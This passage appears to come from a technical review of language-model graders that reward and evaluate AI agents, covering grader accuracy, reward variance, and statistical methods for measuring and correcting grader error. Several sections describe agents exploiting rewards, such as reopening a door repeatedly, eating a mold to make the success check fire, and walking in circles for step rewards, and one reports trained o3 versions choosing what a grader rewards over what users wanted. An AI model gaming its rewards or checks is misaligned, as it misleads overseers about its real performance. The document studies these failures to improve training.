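| Grader | Strong agent, easy tasks: without answer | With answer | Weak agent, hard tasks: without answer | With answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 95.6% | 96.6% | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 77.8% |
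| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6% | 93.3% | 71.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 91.4% | 73.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.7% | 90.5% | 70.8% | 73.4% |

Providing the correct answer helped all five graders when they graded the weak agent, but lowered the alignment of three of them when they graded the strong one. The default of full marks explains much of this. A grader that always gives full marks has an alignment equal to the agent's average score, so it looks accurate when the agent is usually right. The default would also explain why the graders score so similarly without the answer. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment on hard tasks rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents but by at most 1 point for the other three.

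Giving the graders the correct answer lowered alignment by an average of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini across all agents and difficulties. Verma and colleagues conclude that these graders rely too heavily on the reference answer and penalise sequences that differ from it but work equally well. To test this, they replaced the correct answer with one from a different task. On Llama 3.3 70B's attempts at hard tasks, Gemini's alignment was 84.6% without an answer and 78.9% with either the correct answer or the wrong one.

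This is hard to reconcile with anchoring, which they take it to prove. If Gemini had compared each sequence with the wrong answer, it would have rejected most of the correct ones and its alignment would have collapsed. It seems more likely that the presence of any reference, or the prompt change that came with it, made Gemini stricter. QwQ-32B's alignment hardly changed in this test, at 84.4%, 84.6% and 84.6%. In the main results, however, it reached 87.5% on the same tasks with the correct answer, so the two sets of figures are not fully consistent.

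When Qwen3-32B graded Llama 3.3 70B, a rubric with a separate question for each aspect raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. When QwQ-32B graded SmolLM3-3B, the rubric raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones, but the free-form prompt was 0.8 points better on hard tasks. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points.

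Language models still tend to give too much credit when they grade with rubrics, as they did in step labels. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a model and three psychologists scored agents' runs with the same fixed rubrics. The model's and psychologists' scores matched exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. Where they differed, the model had most often given full credit for a criterion that the psychologists considered only partly met.

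The choice of reference also affected which grader ranked best. With the correct answer in the prompt, QwQ-32B was closest to Verma and colleagues' program, but GPT-OSS-120B was closest to a human annotator on a sample of 120 tasks. The annotator agreed with the program on only 82.5% of verdicts about arguments, because the program penalises extra arguments that are valid but unnecessary.

### The case for model graders

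Model graders have these faults, but the alternatives are often worse or too expensive. Wang and colleagues point out that human grading is slow and costly because a run on a desktop computer can last hundreds of steps, each dependent on the ones before. An ordinary model review cost $0.23 in Kaddour and colleagues' study, so reviewing 10,000 patches at that rate would cost $2,300. People can then label a small sample, and researchers can use those labels to correct the average for the grader's known errors.

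Scripts are even cheaper, but they reject valid work, as Lù and colleagues found on web tasks. Shi and colleagues inspected every run on office tasks by hand because the original scripts, which compare the result with a correct file, can mislabel unusual cases.

A script also checks only what its author anticipated. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a program with eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. A rule written afterwards caught all 50 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the original program had passed.

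## Does a more accurate score train a better agent?

A grader's accuracy on stored runs is an average over the steps that some earlier agent took. An agent that trains on the grader's scores takes different steps, and it repeats whichever ones earn the most reward. A grader can therefore be accurate on stored runs and still train a bad agent.

### A grader that is right on 95% of steps

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 0.25 each time the agent completes one of the four subtasks in the key-and-door task. Unlocking the door also opens it, and the grader's only mistake is to give the reward for unlocking again whenever the agent reopens the door. The stored runs come from a partly trained agent that reopens the door on 5% of steps, so the grader is right on the other 95%.

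An agent that goes straight to the goal earns four rewards totalling 1. Another agent unlocks the door at step 10, then closes and reopens it until the run ends at step 200. It earns 0.25 for the key, 0.25 for unlocking the door and 0.25 for each of the 95 times it reopens the door, a total of 24.25. Training favours the second agent. On that agent's runs, the grader is wrong on 95 of 200 steps, so its accuracy has fallen from 95% to 52.5% although the grader hasn't changed.

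A less accurate grader can be safer. Suppose another grader is right on about 80% of steps, and on the rest, chosen at random, it gives +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. These errors average zero whatever the agent does. The expected total is 0.8 for going straight to the goal and 0.4 for staying at the door. Over a 20-step run, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so training will be slow, but no action reliably earns undeserved reward. This fits Egashira and colleagues' warning about false positives that follow a learnable pattern.

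A grader's accuracy can also change without any such exploit, because an improving agent reaches situations that rarely occur in the stored runs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out the same problem for language models: benchmarks use stored answers, but training applies the reward only to answers from the current model.

Long training may also teach an agent to seek the grader's approval. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that the grader would reward one thing while users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

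### How much the scores vary

Even a perfectly accurate grader teaches slowly if it gives nearly the same score to everything the agent currently does. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that a reward puts in the right order. They compare it with the reward variance,

Var = ½ E[(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))²],

where *y* and *y′* are two outputs drawn independently from the current model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while variance depends on the distances between them and on how often the model produces each output.

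The table shows two imaginary graders for the untrained agent that reaches the goal once in a thousand runs.

| Furthest point reached | Share of runs | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Key | 9% | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Door unlocked | 0.9% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Goal | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 |

Grader A orders all six pairs of outcomes correctly, and Grader B gets one wrong. But B's reward variance is 0.0139, about 14 times A's 0.0010, so the agent will probably take less time to learn to fetch the key with B. B's one error matters later, when the agent learns from it to unlock the door and go no further. Some algorithms rescale the scores within each group of attempts, which helps with small differences but can also magnify the grader's noise.

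Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one whose accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible outputs. A reward has that accuracy if it ranks one output correctly relative to all the others and gets every other pair wrong.

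The second proof assumes a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each output, and both proofs assume exact calculations that real training only approximates. But in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward with a higher variance sometimes led to better results than training on the true reward. The best reward also depended on which model was being trained, so a grader's accuracy alone can't show how well a model will learn from its scores. These results are for single answers to prompts and may differ for runs of many steps.

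### Motif and ONI

Early work on model-written rewards mostly judged them by the agents they trained. In Motif, Klissarov and colleagues used the short messages that NetHack displays on 10% to 20% of its screens. They collected messages from runs by an agent at various stages of training. The largest version of Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and chose the better one or neither, and a small network learned a reward *r*(*m*) for each message *m* from these choices. The program then gives the agent

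*r*(*m*) / *N*(*m*)^β

if *r*(*m*) reaches a threshold, and nothing otherwise. *N*(*m*) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current run, so repeated events earn less and less.

The size of β matters. In the door example, if β is 1, the agent that keeps reopening the door earns about 1.54 in total, down from 24.25 but still more than the 1 it would get for going straight to the goal. If β is 2, it earns only 0.66.

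An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself, and combining the two rewards worked even better. Motif's agents also made progress on the tasks of reaching the third and fourth dungeon levels, while agents trained on the game's reward alone, or with an added reward for novelty, never succeeded. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the novelty reward produced a better final agent than Motif did. Rewards from larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents, which suggests that better judgements help. But these experiments measured the agents' performance and behaviour, not how often the model chose the right message.

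On the task of finding the Oracle, the agent trained with Motif and the game's reward succeeded in about 30% of runs, although it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the player hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. If the agent then survived near a monster without attacking it, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle, and the environment's check would record a success.

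The error was in the environment's success check, and the agent exploited it using survival skills learned from Motif's reward. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because combining two rewards that each seem sensible produced unwanted behaviour. With a reworded prompt of similar meaning, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon to find the Oracle. Testing the two prompts on stored messages might have shown little difference between them.

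Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training begins. ONI, the system that Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, labels messages from the agent's own runs while it trains. They tried three kinds of reward:

- a table that stores a label of helpful or unhelpful for each message and gives no reward for messages without a label,
- a network that predicts these labels, so it can also judge new messages,
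- a network trained on comparisons between messages, as in Motif.

The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much slower than the game, so in a run of 2 billion steps lasting about 20 hours it labelled around 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. The program sends it the newest messages first, so that its labels cover new parts of the game as the agent reaches them. ONI matched Motif on several tasks with rare rewards without needing a collection of earlier runs. This result again measures the performance of the trained agents, not the accuracy of the labels.

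*LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the choice of grader can matter a great deal. The study had language models score each action in a fixed set of household runs, then trained a small agent on those runs alone. With detailed instructions, the agent completed 12.0% of tasks when Llama 3 8B gave the scores, 16.8% with PaLM, 65.6% with GPT-4 Turbo and 66.4% with Gemini 1.0 Pro. With vaguer instructions, Gemini's lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from under 1 percentage point to 17. The stronger models probably gave more accurate scores, but the comparison reports only the agents' success, so it doesn't show how much the accuracy of the scores affected the results.

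### Reward flooding

A language model can also write a program that computes the reward, instead of scoring each step itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested programs written by Claude Haiku 4.5 on nine MiniGrid tasks and four simulated robot tasks. It compared five conditions: no extra reward, a program written in one attempt, a program revised up to three times after short training trials, a reward written by people, and a reward for novelty. Most conditions had ten repetitions. The table shows average success rates on four of the tasks, in per cent.

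| Task | No extra reward | One attempt | Revised | Written by people | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 | 10.4 |
| Gap in a lava wall | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 | 6.1 |

One program for the key-and-door task gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. If reaching the goal is worth 1, fifty steps forward earn the same reward. The paper calls this failure "reward flooding", because rewards for single steps outweigh the reward for finishing. The other common failure was an error about the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action.

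Programs written in one attempt averaged 58.3%, but their results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. When five of these programs each trained agents from five random starting points, the choice of program accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. Testing a single program is therefore a poor way to judge how well the model usually writes rewards.

The revised programs also benefited from a prompt that listed common mistakes. When both conditions had the same detailed prompt, revision produced no statistically reliable gain in any of the six comparisons (three models on two tasks). All of these results concern the trained agents. The experiments did not compare the programs' rewards with reference scores at each step.

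### The same score with different results

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o writes code that divides a robot task into subtasks and computes overall progress. The main method rewards the change in progress, a form of reward shaping that preserves the optimal policy, and adds a bonus for success. When the agent instead received the progress score itself as a reward at every step, its success rate rose and then fell, while its total reward kept rising.

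A likely reason is that an agent can collect this reward by staying close to the goal. An agent that stays at 0.9 progress for 500 steps gets a total reward of 450. Both versions compute progress the same way, so their progress scores are equally accurate on the same runs. The difference must come from how the program uses those scores, although the second version also seems to lack the success bonus.

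The paper also tested an "oracle" reward, which experts had written for each environment. Using this reward instead of the model-written one substantially lowered success. If researchers had treated the expert reward as the reference, they would have counted every disagreement as an error in the model-written reward, even though it trained the better agent. The experiments measured success but did not check the progress scores against labels.

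### Milestones that change with the agent

A list of subtasks can become outdated as an agent finds better ways to do a task. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ADMIRE, a method for training agents that operate phones. A language model reads a successful run and writes a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". When the agent finds a better route, the model revises the list. Another program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the texts are similar enough.

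In a successful run, only the steps that reach a milestone get extra reward. In a failed run, every step gets a reward equal to the share of milestones the agent reached, and the steps that reached them get a bonus. The table shows success rates on the AndroidWorld benchmark, in per cent.

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.1 | 32.8 |
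| Final outcome only | 26.7 | 39.7 |
| Step-by-step process reward | 27.5 | 36.2 |
| Fixed milestones written by people | 28.4 | 41.4 |
| ADMIRE | 31.0 | 44.0 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 116 tasks, so ADMIRE completed three more tasks than fixed milestones with each model. On a second benchmark, the larger model did slightly better with fixed milestones (63.0% versus 61.1%), so the advantage of updating the list is uncertain. On the hardest tasks, the larger model's success rate was 14.3% before training, 9.5% after training with outcome rewards and 19.0% after training with ADMIRE. These rates appear to represent three, two and four tasks out of 21.

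Zheng, Mo and colleagues report that human evaluators judged the milestones to be of high quality. That judgment concerns the choice of milestones, and the main results do not show how often the text comparison credits a milestone that the agent failed to reach. Because the comparison uses descriptions of actions, it might credit a click on the search button that had no effect.

### Measuring both accuracy and training

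In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured both the accuracy of a model's scores and their effect on training in Connect Four. They gave GLM-5.3-Flash 80 pairs of moves, each with one move better than the other. It returned valid scores for 76 pairs and scored the better move higher in 71 of them (93%). They also checked 9,954 stored scores for individual moves against the game's rules, and 79.8% had the right sign or were correctly neutral. But 556 of the 3,444 avoidable mistakes had a positive score.

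Agents trained with these scores won 96 of 180 games, compared with 93 for agents trained only on game results. When Luan and colleagues tested agents from ten training runs per condition under common rules, each group won 133 of 200 games. A fairly accurate grader thus brought no visible benefit. One reason may be that the program added a score only when it found a stored score for the exact position and move. In the first three training runs, it found a match in 34% of lookups, and even then the score could be zero.

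A separate experiment used a dense reward computed from fixed rules instead of a language model's scores. The table shows how many of 60 games each agent won.

| Training run | Result of the game only | With the rule-based reward | With its sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| 3 | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 103 (57.2%) | 84 (46.7%) | 5 (2.8%) |

Reversing the reward's sign made the agents play very badly, so the reward clearly affected what they learned. But agents trained with the correct sign never did better than agents trained on the game's result alone. One possible reason is that the rules reward threats, and a player can make several threats in a game without winning. Luan and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that the rules are an imperfect measure of a move's quality. With only three training runs, the size of the drop in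 performance is also uncertain.

### What to measure again after training

The grader's accuracy needs to be measured again on runs by the trained agent, against the same reference as before. A large drop, such as the one from 95% to 52.5% in the door example, shows that the agent has moved to situations that the grader scores inaccurately. The false positive rate is especially important to check.

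It also helps to count rewards by type of action. In the door example, this would show that 95 of the agent's 97 rewards came from reopening the door. It would also show which actions earned rewards for the agent that walked in circles.

Researchers should compare total reward and success at several points during training. If the reward rises while success falls, as it did for the robot agents, an earlier version of the agent may be better than the final one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* uses an automatic warning that goes off when the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. The warning is not always right. In a small test on the corridor task, success rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers removed the warning. It also went off every time on running tasks that had no definition of success.

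The success check may also have become unreliable. The recorded success rate of Motif's agent looked like progress, but the dungeon level it reached would have shown that it wasn't searching for the Oracle, so people should watch a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

Finally, the variation in scores should be measured again among the trained agent's attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets nearly the same score, the agent can learn little more from the scores, even if they are correct. If the scores still vary but no longer match the reference, further training will probably make the agent worse.

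## How should such a measurement be designed and reported?

An imaginary study of the key-and-door task could test whether a particular language model can replace the hand-written checks that reward an agent in training. A claim like "this grader is accurate" would be too vague to test. Every ten steps, a program would show the model the latest screens and ask which of the four conditions now hold. The program would give the agent a reward of 0.25 the first time the model reports each condition as met.

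### From the claim to the runs

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI bodies, starts with the purpose of the measurement because every later choice depends on it. In training, an undeserved reward is usually worse than a missed one, so the researchers set a limit on undeserved rewards before they collect any data. The grader passes only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the share of runs with an undeserved reward is below 5%. This rules out a very small study, because a grader with a true rate of 5% would give no undeserved rewards in 60 independent runs 4.6% of the time.

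The reference is a program that reads the four conditions from the game's memory at the step the grader is judging. The researchers still have to settle borderline cases in advance, for example by deciding that an agent standing in the doorway is not yet in the second room.

The study uses 160 layouts with different grid sizes and positions for the key and door, because a single puzzle is only one task. The researchers write and revise the prompt on 40 layouts and hold out the other 120. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems with model graders rarely separate the data for tuning a grader from the data for validating it. Awuni and colleagues made a similar split in their study of family preference. They assigned 134 prompts to exploration and 66 to confirmation before the analysis, and they set their rules for excluding models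 and annotators before computing any preference scores. The key-and-door study also needs a rule for answers that the program cannot parse. Counting them as "no" is sensible, because the program would treat them that way in training.

Four agents attempt every held-out layout: one that moves at random, one that is half trained, a solver that takes the shortest route, and one trained on this grader's rewards. The fourth agent has to be trained during the study, so the study has two stages, with the same grader in both. Each agent makes two attempts per layout, for a total of 960 runs. In the second attempt, the program makes the agent drop the key a few steps after picking it up, so that a grader that detects the pickup but misses the drop will give a false yes. The random agent will often fail to reach the key, so researchers should report how many runs actually contained a setback.

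The researchers then freeze the model version, the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the model's answers are) and the number of screens the model sees. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that rewording a prompt, switching the judge or changing the temperature can alter results enough to reverse rankings. Ordinary confidence intervals leave out this variation, and collecting more data narrows them without making the result depend any less on the prompt. Freezing the configuration is enough for a claim about this grader alone, but a claim about language models in general would require testing several models and prompts and reporting how much the results vary between them.

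The grader must not have access to the reference scores, even indirectly. Obvious leaks include a file name such as "success_017" or a message that the agent has reached the goal. The length of a finished run is a less obvious leak, but it often reveals the outcome because successful runs end early and failed runs continue to the time limit. Giving the grader exactly the ten-step window it would get in training avoids this.

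### Why steps in one run are not independent

Suppose the agent stops in the doorway at step 50 and the grader mistakes the doorway for the second room. If the agent stays there, the grader will probably be wrong again at steps 60, 70 and 80, and all four errors will have the same cause.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for repeated attempts at the same tasks, as the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. It can equally describe steps grouped into runs. As with a panel of graders whose errors are correlated, *n* steps from runs of *m* steps each carry about as much information as

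*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

AgentProcessBench has 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs, or about 8.5 per run. With an assumed ρ of 0.3, the effective sample is 8,509 / (1 + 7.5 × 0.3), or about 2,600 steps. This estimate is too high because the formula assumes runs of equal length. In Fan and colleagues' figures, successful HotpotQA runs averaged 2.7 steps and failed τ²-Bench runs averaged 15.8. Accounting for such differences lowers the effective sample to about 2,200 steps at most.

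The runs aren't independent either, since five agents attempted each of the 200 tasks. If steps from different runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample would be about 1,300 steps, even if all runs were the same length. The best grader's step accuracy of 81.6% would have a 95% interval of ±0.8 points with 8,509 independent steps, ±1.5 with 2,600 and ±2.1 with 1,300.

Real correlations can be higher than these. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, repeated attempts at the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.48. At that value, five attempts at one task give about as much information as 1.7 attempts at different tasks.

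For a simple average such as accuracy, a formula can give the correct standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which in their simplest form are

SE = (1/*n*) √(Σ_c (Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ,c − s̄))²),

where *s*ᵢ,c is the score on item *i* in cluster *c*, and s̄ is the overall average. The formula adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them, so errors that occur together count for more. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 when Miller grouped questions by passage.

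### Resampling whole tasks

F1, tau-b and AUROC have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap works for all of them. It estimates how much a result would vary if the researchers repeated the study with other tasks. For the held-out layouts, a program

1. draws 120 layouts at random with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all,
2. takes every run and every step that belongs to each drawn layout,
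3. recomputes the statistic from these data,
4. repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two graders, the program scores both on the same drawn layouts and records the difference each time. Miller recommends such paired comparisons because they remove the variation caused by differences in task difficulty.

ClawsBench averages the results within each task before resampling, which gives every task the same weight. Pooling all steps instead gives a failed run of 200 steps ten times the weight of a successful run of 20. Either choice can be right, but they can produce different figures, so the report has to state which one it uses.

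The right unit to resample is sometimes unclear. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) resamples whole runs because the steps within them are correlated. That is sufficient only if runs of the same task are not also correlated. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of video models, compares interval widths at several levels of resampling. Resampling whole videos captured nearly all the dependence, and coarser groups only widened the intervals.

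Very coarse groups cause a different problem, because they leave too few groups to resample reliably. SWE-bench Verified draws on only twelve code repositories, one of which supplies 46% of the problems, so *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) resamples problems and uses repositories only as a sensitivity check. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from five clusters but warns that they do not indicate a large effective sample. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for samples of fewer than 100 items, where its intervals were often wrong in simulations. Layouts are easy to generate in a grid world, so this study holds out 120. Where tasks are scarce, a mixed model, which estimates the variation between tasks directly, may do better. NIST, the US standards institute, tried such models on data from 22 language models and found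 that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

The key-and-door results might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Runs | Runs with an undeserved reward | 95% interval | Completed subtasks rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 240 | 4 (1.7%) | 0.4–3.3% | 93% |
| Half trained | 240 | 5 (2.1%) | 0.4–4.2% | 95% |
| Solver | 240 | 2 (0.8%) | 0–2.1% | 97% |
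| Trained on the grader's rewards | 240 | 60 (25.0%) | 18–32% | 96% |

The first three agents pass, but the fourth fails because it has learned to stop in the doorway. The original claim is therefore false. The researchers can still report that the grader is accurate for agents that did not train on its scores, so it might be useful for evaluating finished runs. Reporting only the average error rate over all 960 runs, 7.4%, would hide both results.

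### The limit set by an unreliable reference

Now suppose a robot does the same task in a real room, where no program can read the conditions. People rate its progress from videos of the runs, and their ratings contain some random error. A reference's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from true differences.

If a rating equals the true progress plus an independent error, its covariance with the true progress equals the variance of the true progress. The correlation between a perfect grader and the ratings is therefore

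√(variance of true progress / variance of ratings) = √reliability.

If the reference scores have a reliability of 0.8, a perfect grader is expected to correlate with them at only √0.8, or about 0.89. A grader with a correlation of 0.85 may therefore be close to perfect, although 0.85 looks mediocre.

Two raters are enough to estimate reliability. If their ratings have a correlation *r*, the reliability of their average is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), so a correlation of 0.67 gives 0.80. The square root of the reliability is the limit on how well a perfect grader can correlate with the average rating, and most people would fall short of it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) therefore also reports how well one person's ratings agree with the average of the others. In the robot example, a third rater would be expected to have a correlation of about 0.73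 with the average of the first two. A grader at 0.80 would then agree with the average rating better than a typical person does, but still fall short of the limit.

Reliability depends on the runs as well as the raters. If true progress has a variance of 0.08 and the errors have a variance of 0.02, the reliability is 0.8. On runs by a strong robot that nearly always gets far, the variance of true progress might be only 0.02, which lowers the reliability to 0.5 and the limit on the correlation to 0.71, even if the raters are just as careful. The limit for a correlation within runs has to be calculated from ratings compared within runs.

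The limit also assumes that the grader's errors are independent of the raters'. If a bad camera angle hides the dropped key from both, the correlation between their scores can exceed 0.89. The workers' ratings in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) had a reliability of only 0.093, which implies a limit of about 0.30. The paper similarly warns against treating this limit as a ceiling for every comparison between the model and the workers.

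Reliable ratings can still measure the wrong thing. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 for the experts but 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowdworkers. Both groups' average ratings were reliable, so correcting for random error would not have revealed the problem. A report of a correlation "with human ratings" must therefore specify whose ratings they were.

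### Correcting a completion rate

Suppose the researchers want to know how often the robot finishes the task. The grader judges 1,000 runs and reports that 70% are done. Its sensitivity (another name for recall) is 0.95, and its specificity is 0.60, so it accepts 40% of the unfinished runs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening:

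corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected share of finished runs is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. As a check, if the model marks 95% of the finished runs and 40% of the unfinished runs as finished, it marks about 70% of all runs as finished. The denominator is Youden's *J*, and when it is small, the formula magnifies errors in the measured rates.

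The grader's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from runs that people have labelled. Suppose people label another 200 runs, chosen at random from the same collection, and find that about 55% of them finished. The table compares four ways of using the data, assuming all runs are independent.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's reported rate | 70% | 67–73% |
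| Rogan–Gladen correction | 55% | 44–65% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 55% | 48–61% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 55% | 49–60% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and excludes the true value. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone, so with this method the 1,000 model judgements make the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the grader helps. In their test on pairs of chatbot answers, no grader met these conditions, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. If the specificity in the robot example were also 0.95, the margin of error would fall to about ±5 points, compared with ±7 for human labels alone.

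Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, favour prediction-powered inference, the method in the last row. Its basic form takes the grader's average minus the human average on the labelled runs, then subtracts this difference from the reported rate. The tuned version gives the grader's judgements less weight when they are poor. Chen and colleagues prove that the basic form already has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, if the labelled runs are a random subset.

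Lee and colleagues object that this condition often fails, because researchers collect labels once and reuse them. Suppose the 200 labelled runs came from a weaker robot that finishes only 20% of the time. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both robots, it would mark 51% of the weaker robot's runs as done, 31 points too many. Subtracting those 31 points from 70% gives 39%, which is far too low. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 55%, because it uses only the error rates from the labelled runs.

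Those error rates may change too. A trained robot's runs may contain more near misses, which could lower the grader's specificity from 0.60 to 0.40. A reported rate of 70% would then correspond to a true rate of 29%, but a correction using the old specificity would give 55%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions, with a *J* of 0.38 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, correctly put the second model ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* separately for each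 model and weakening the claim when *J* is low or differs between them.

There are other ways for the correction to fail:

- **The result is impossible.** With the original error rates, a reported rate of 35% gives a corrected rate of −9%. Either the error rates are wrong for these runs, or the sample is too small.
- **The grader reports nothing.** *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that found no faults in a batch of agent conversations. A reported rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations.
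- **The units differ.** A sensitivity measured on single steps cannot correct a rate for whole runs.
- **The human labels contain errors.** *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured sensitivity and specificity then describe agreement with the annotators. The corrected rate estimates how many runs the annotators would accept.

The intervals in the table are also too narrow if several runs share a task, which Fiedler's analysis doesn't cover. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) combines the correction with a bootstrap. In each of 10,000 rounds, the bootstrap resamples whole papers, draws new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and applies the formula again. The robot study could do the same with room layouts in place of papers.

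Like recalibration, these methods cannot correct individual judgements or make the grader's rewards more accurate, because they show that about 18% of all runs are unfinished runs that the grader accepted, but not which ones. A correction is still needed when agreement is high. Arawjo found that significance tests on raw grader scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement the risk is highest when agreement is almost perfect. One likely reason is that even a small bias towards one agent looks statistically significant when a grader has little random error.

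### What to report

Whatever the measurement is used for, readers need the name of the reference, the base rate, the exact grader and prompt, and the numbers of tasks, runs and steps. They also need separate results for each agent, with intervals and an explanation of what was resampled to compute them. Raw counts, which Pignatelli and colleagues published, are also worth including because they let readers calculate any statistic or baseline missing from the tables.

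| Use of the score | Statistics to report | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a finished subtask | False positive rate, recall for each subtask, precision at the real base rate, runs with an undeserved reward; all repeated after training | Always yes, always no |
| Reward for a change in progress | Within-run correlation of changes, falls detected, false falls | Step counter, constant score |
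| Choosing among attempts | Success rate of the chosen runs, share of pairs ordered correctly within each task | Random choice, majority vote, best possible choice |
| Stopping or moving on | False positives and false negatives at the threshold in use | Stopping after a fixed number of steps |
| Forecasting success | Brier score, calibration error, AUROC within each task | Always forecasting the base rate |
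| Estimating a completion rate | Corrected rate; sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each agent | Reported rate, human labels alone |
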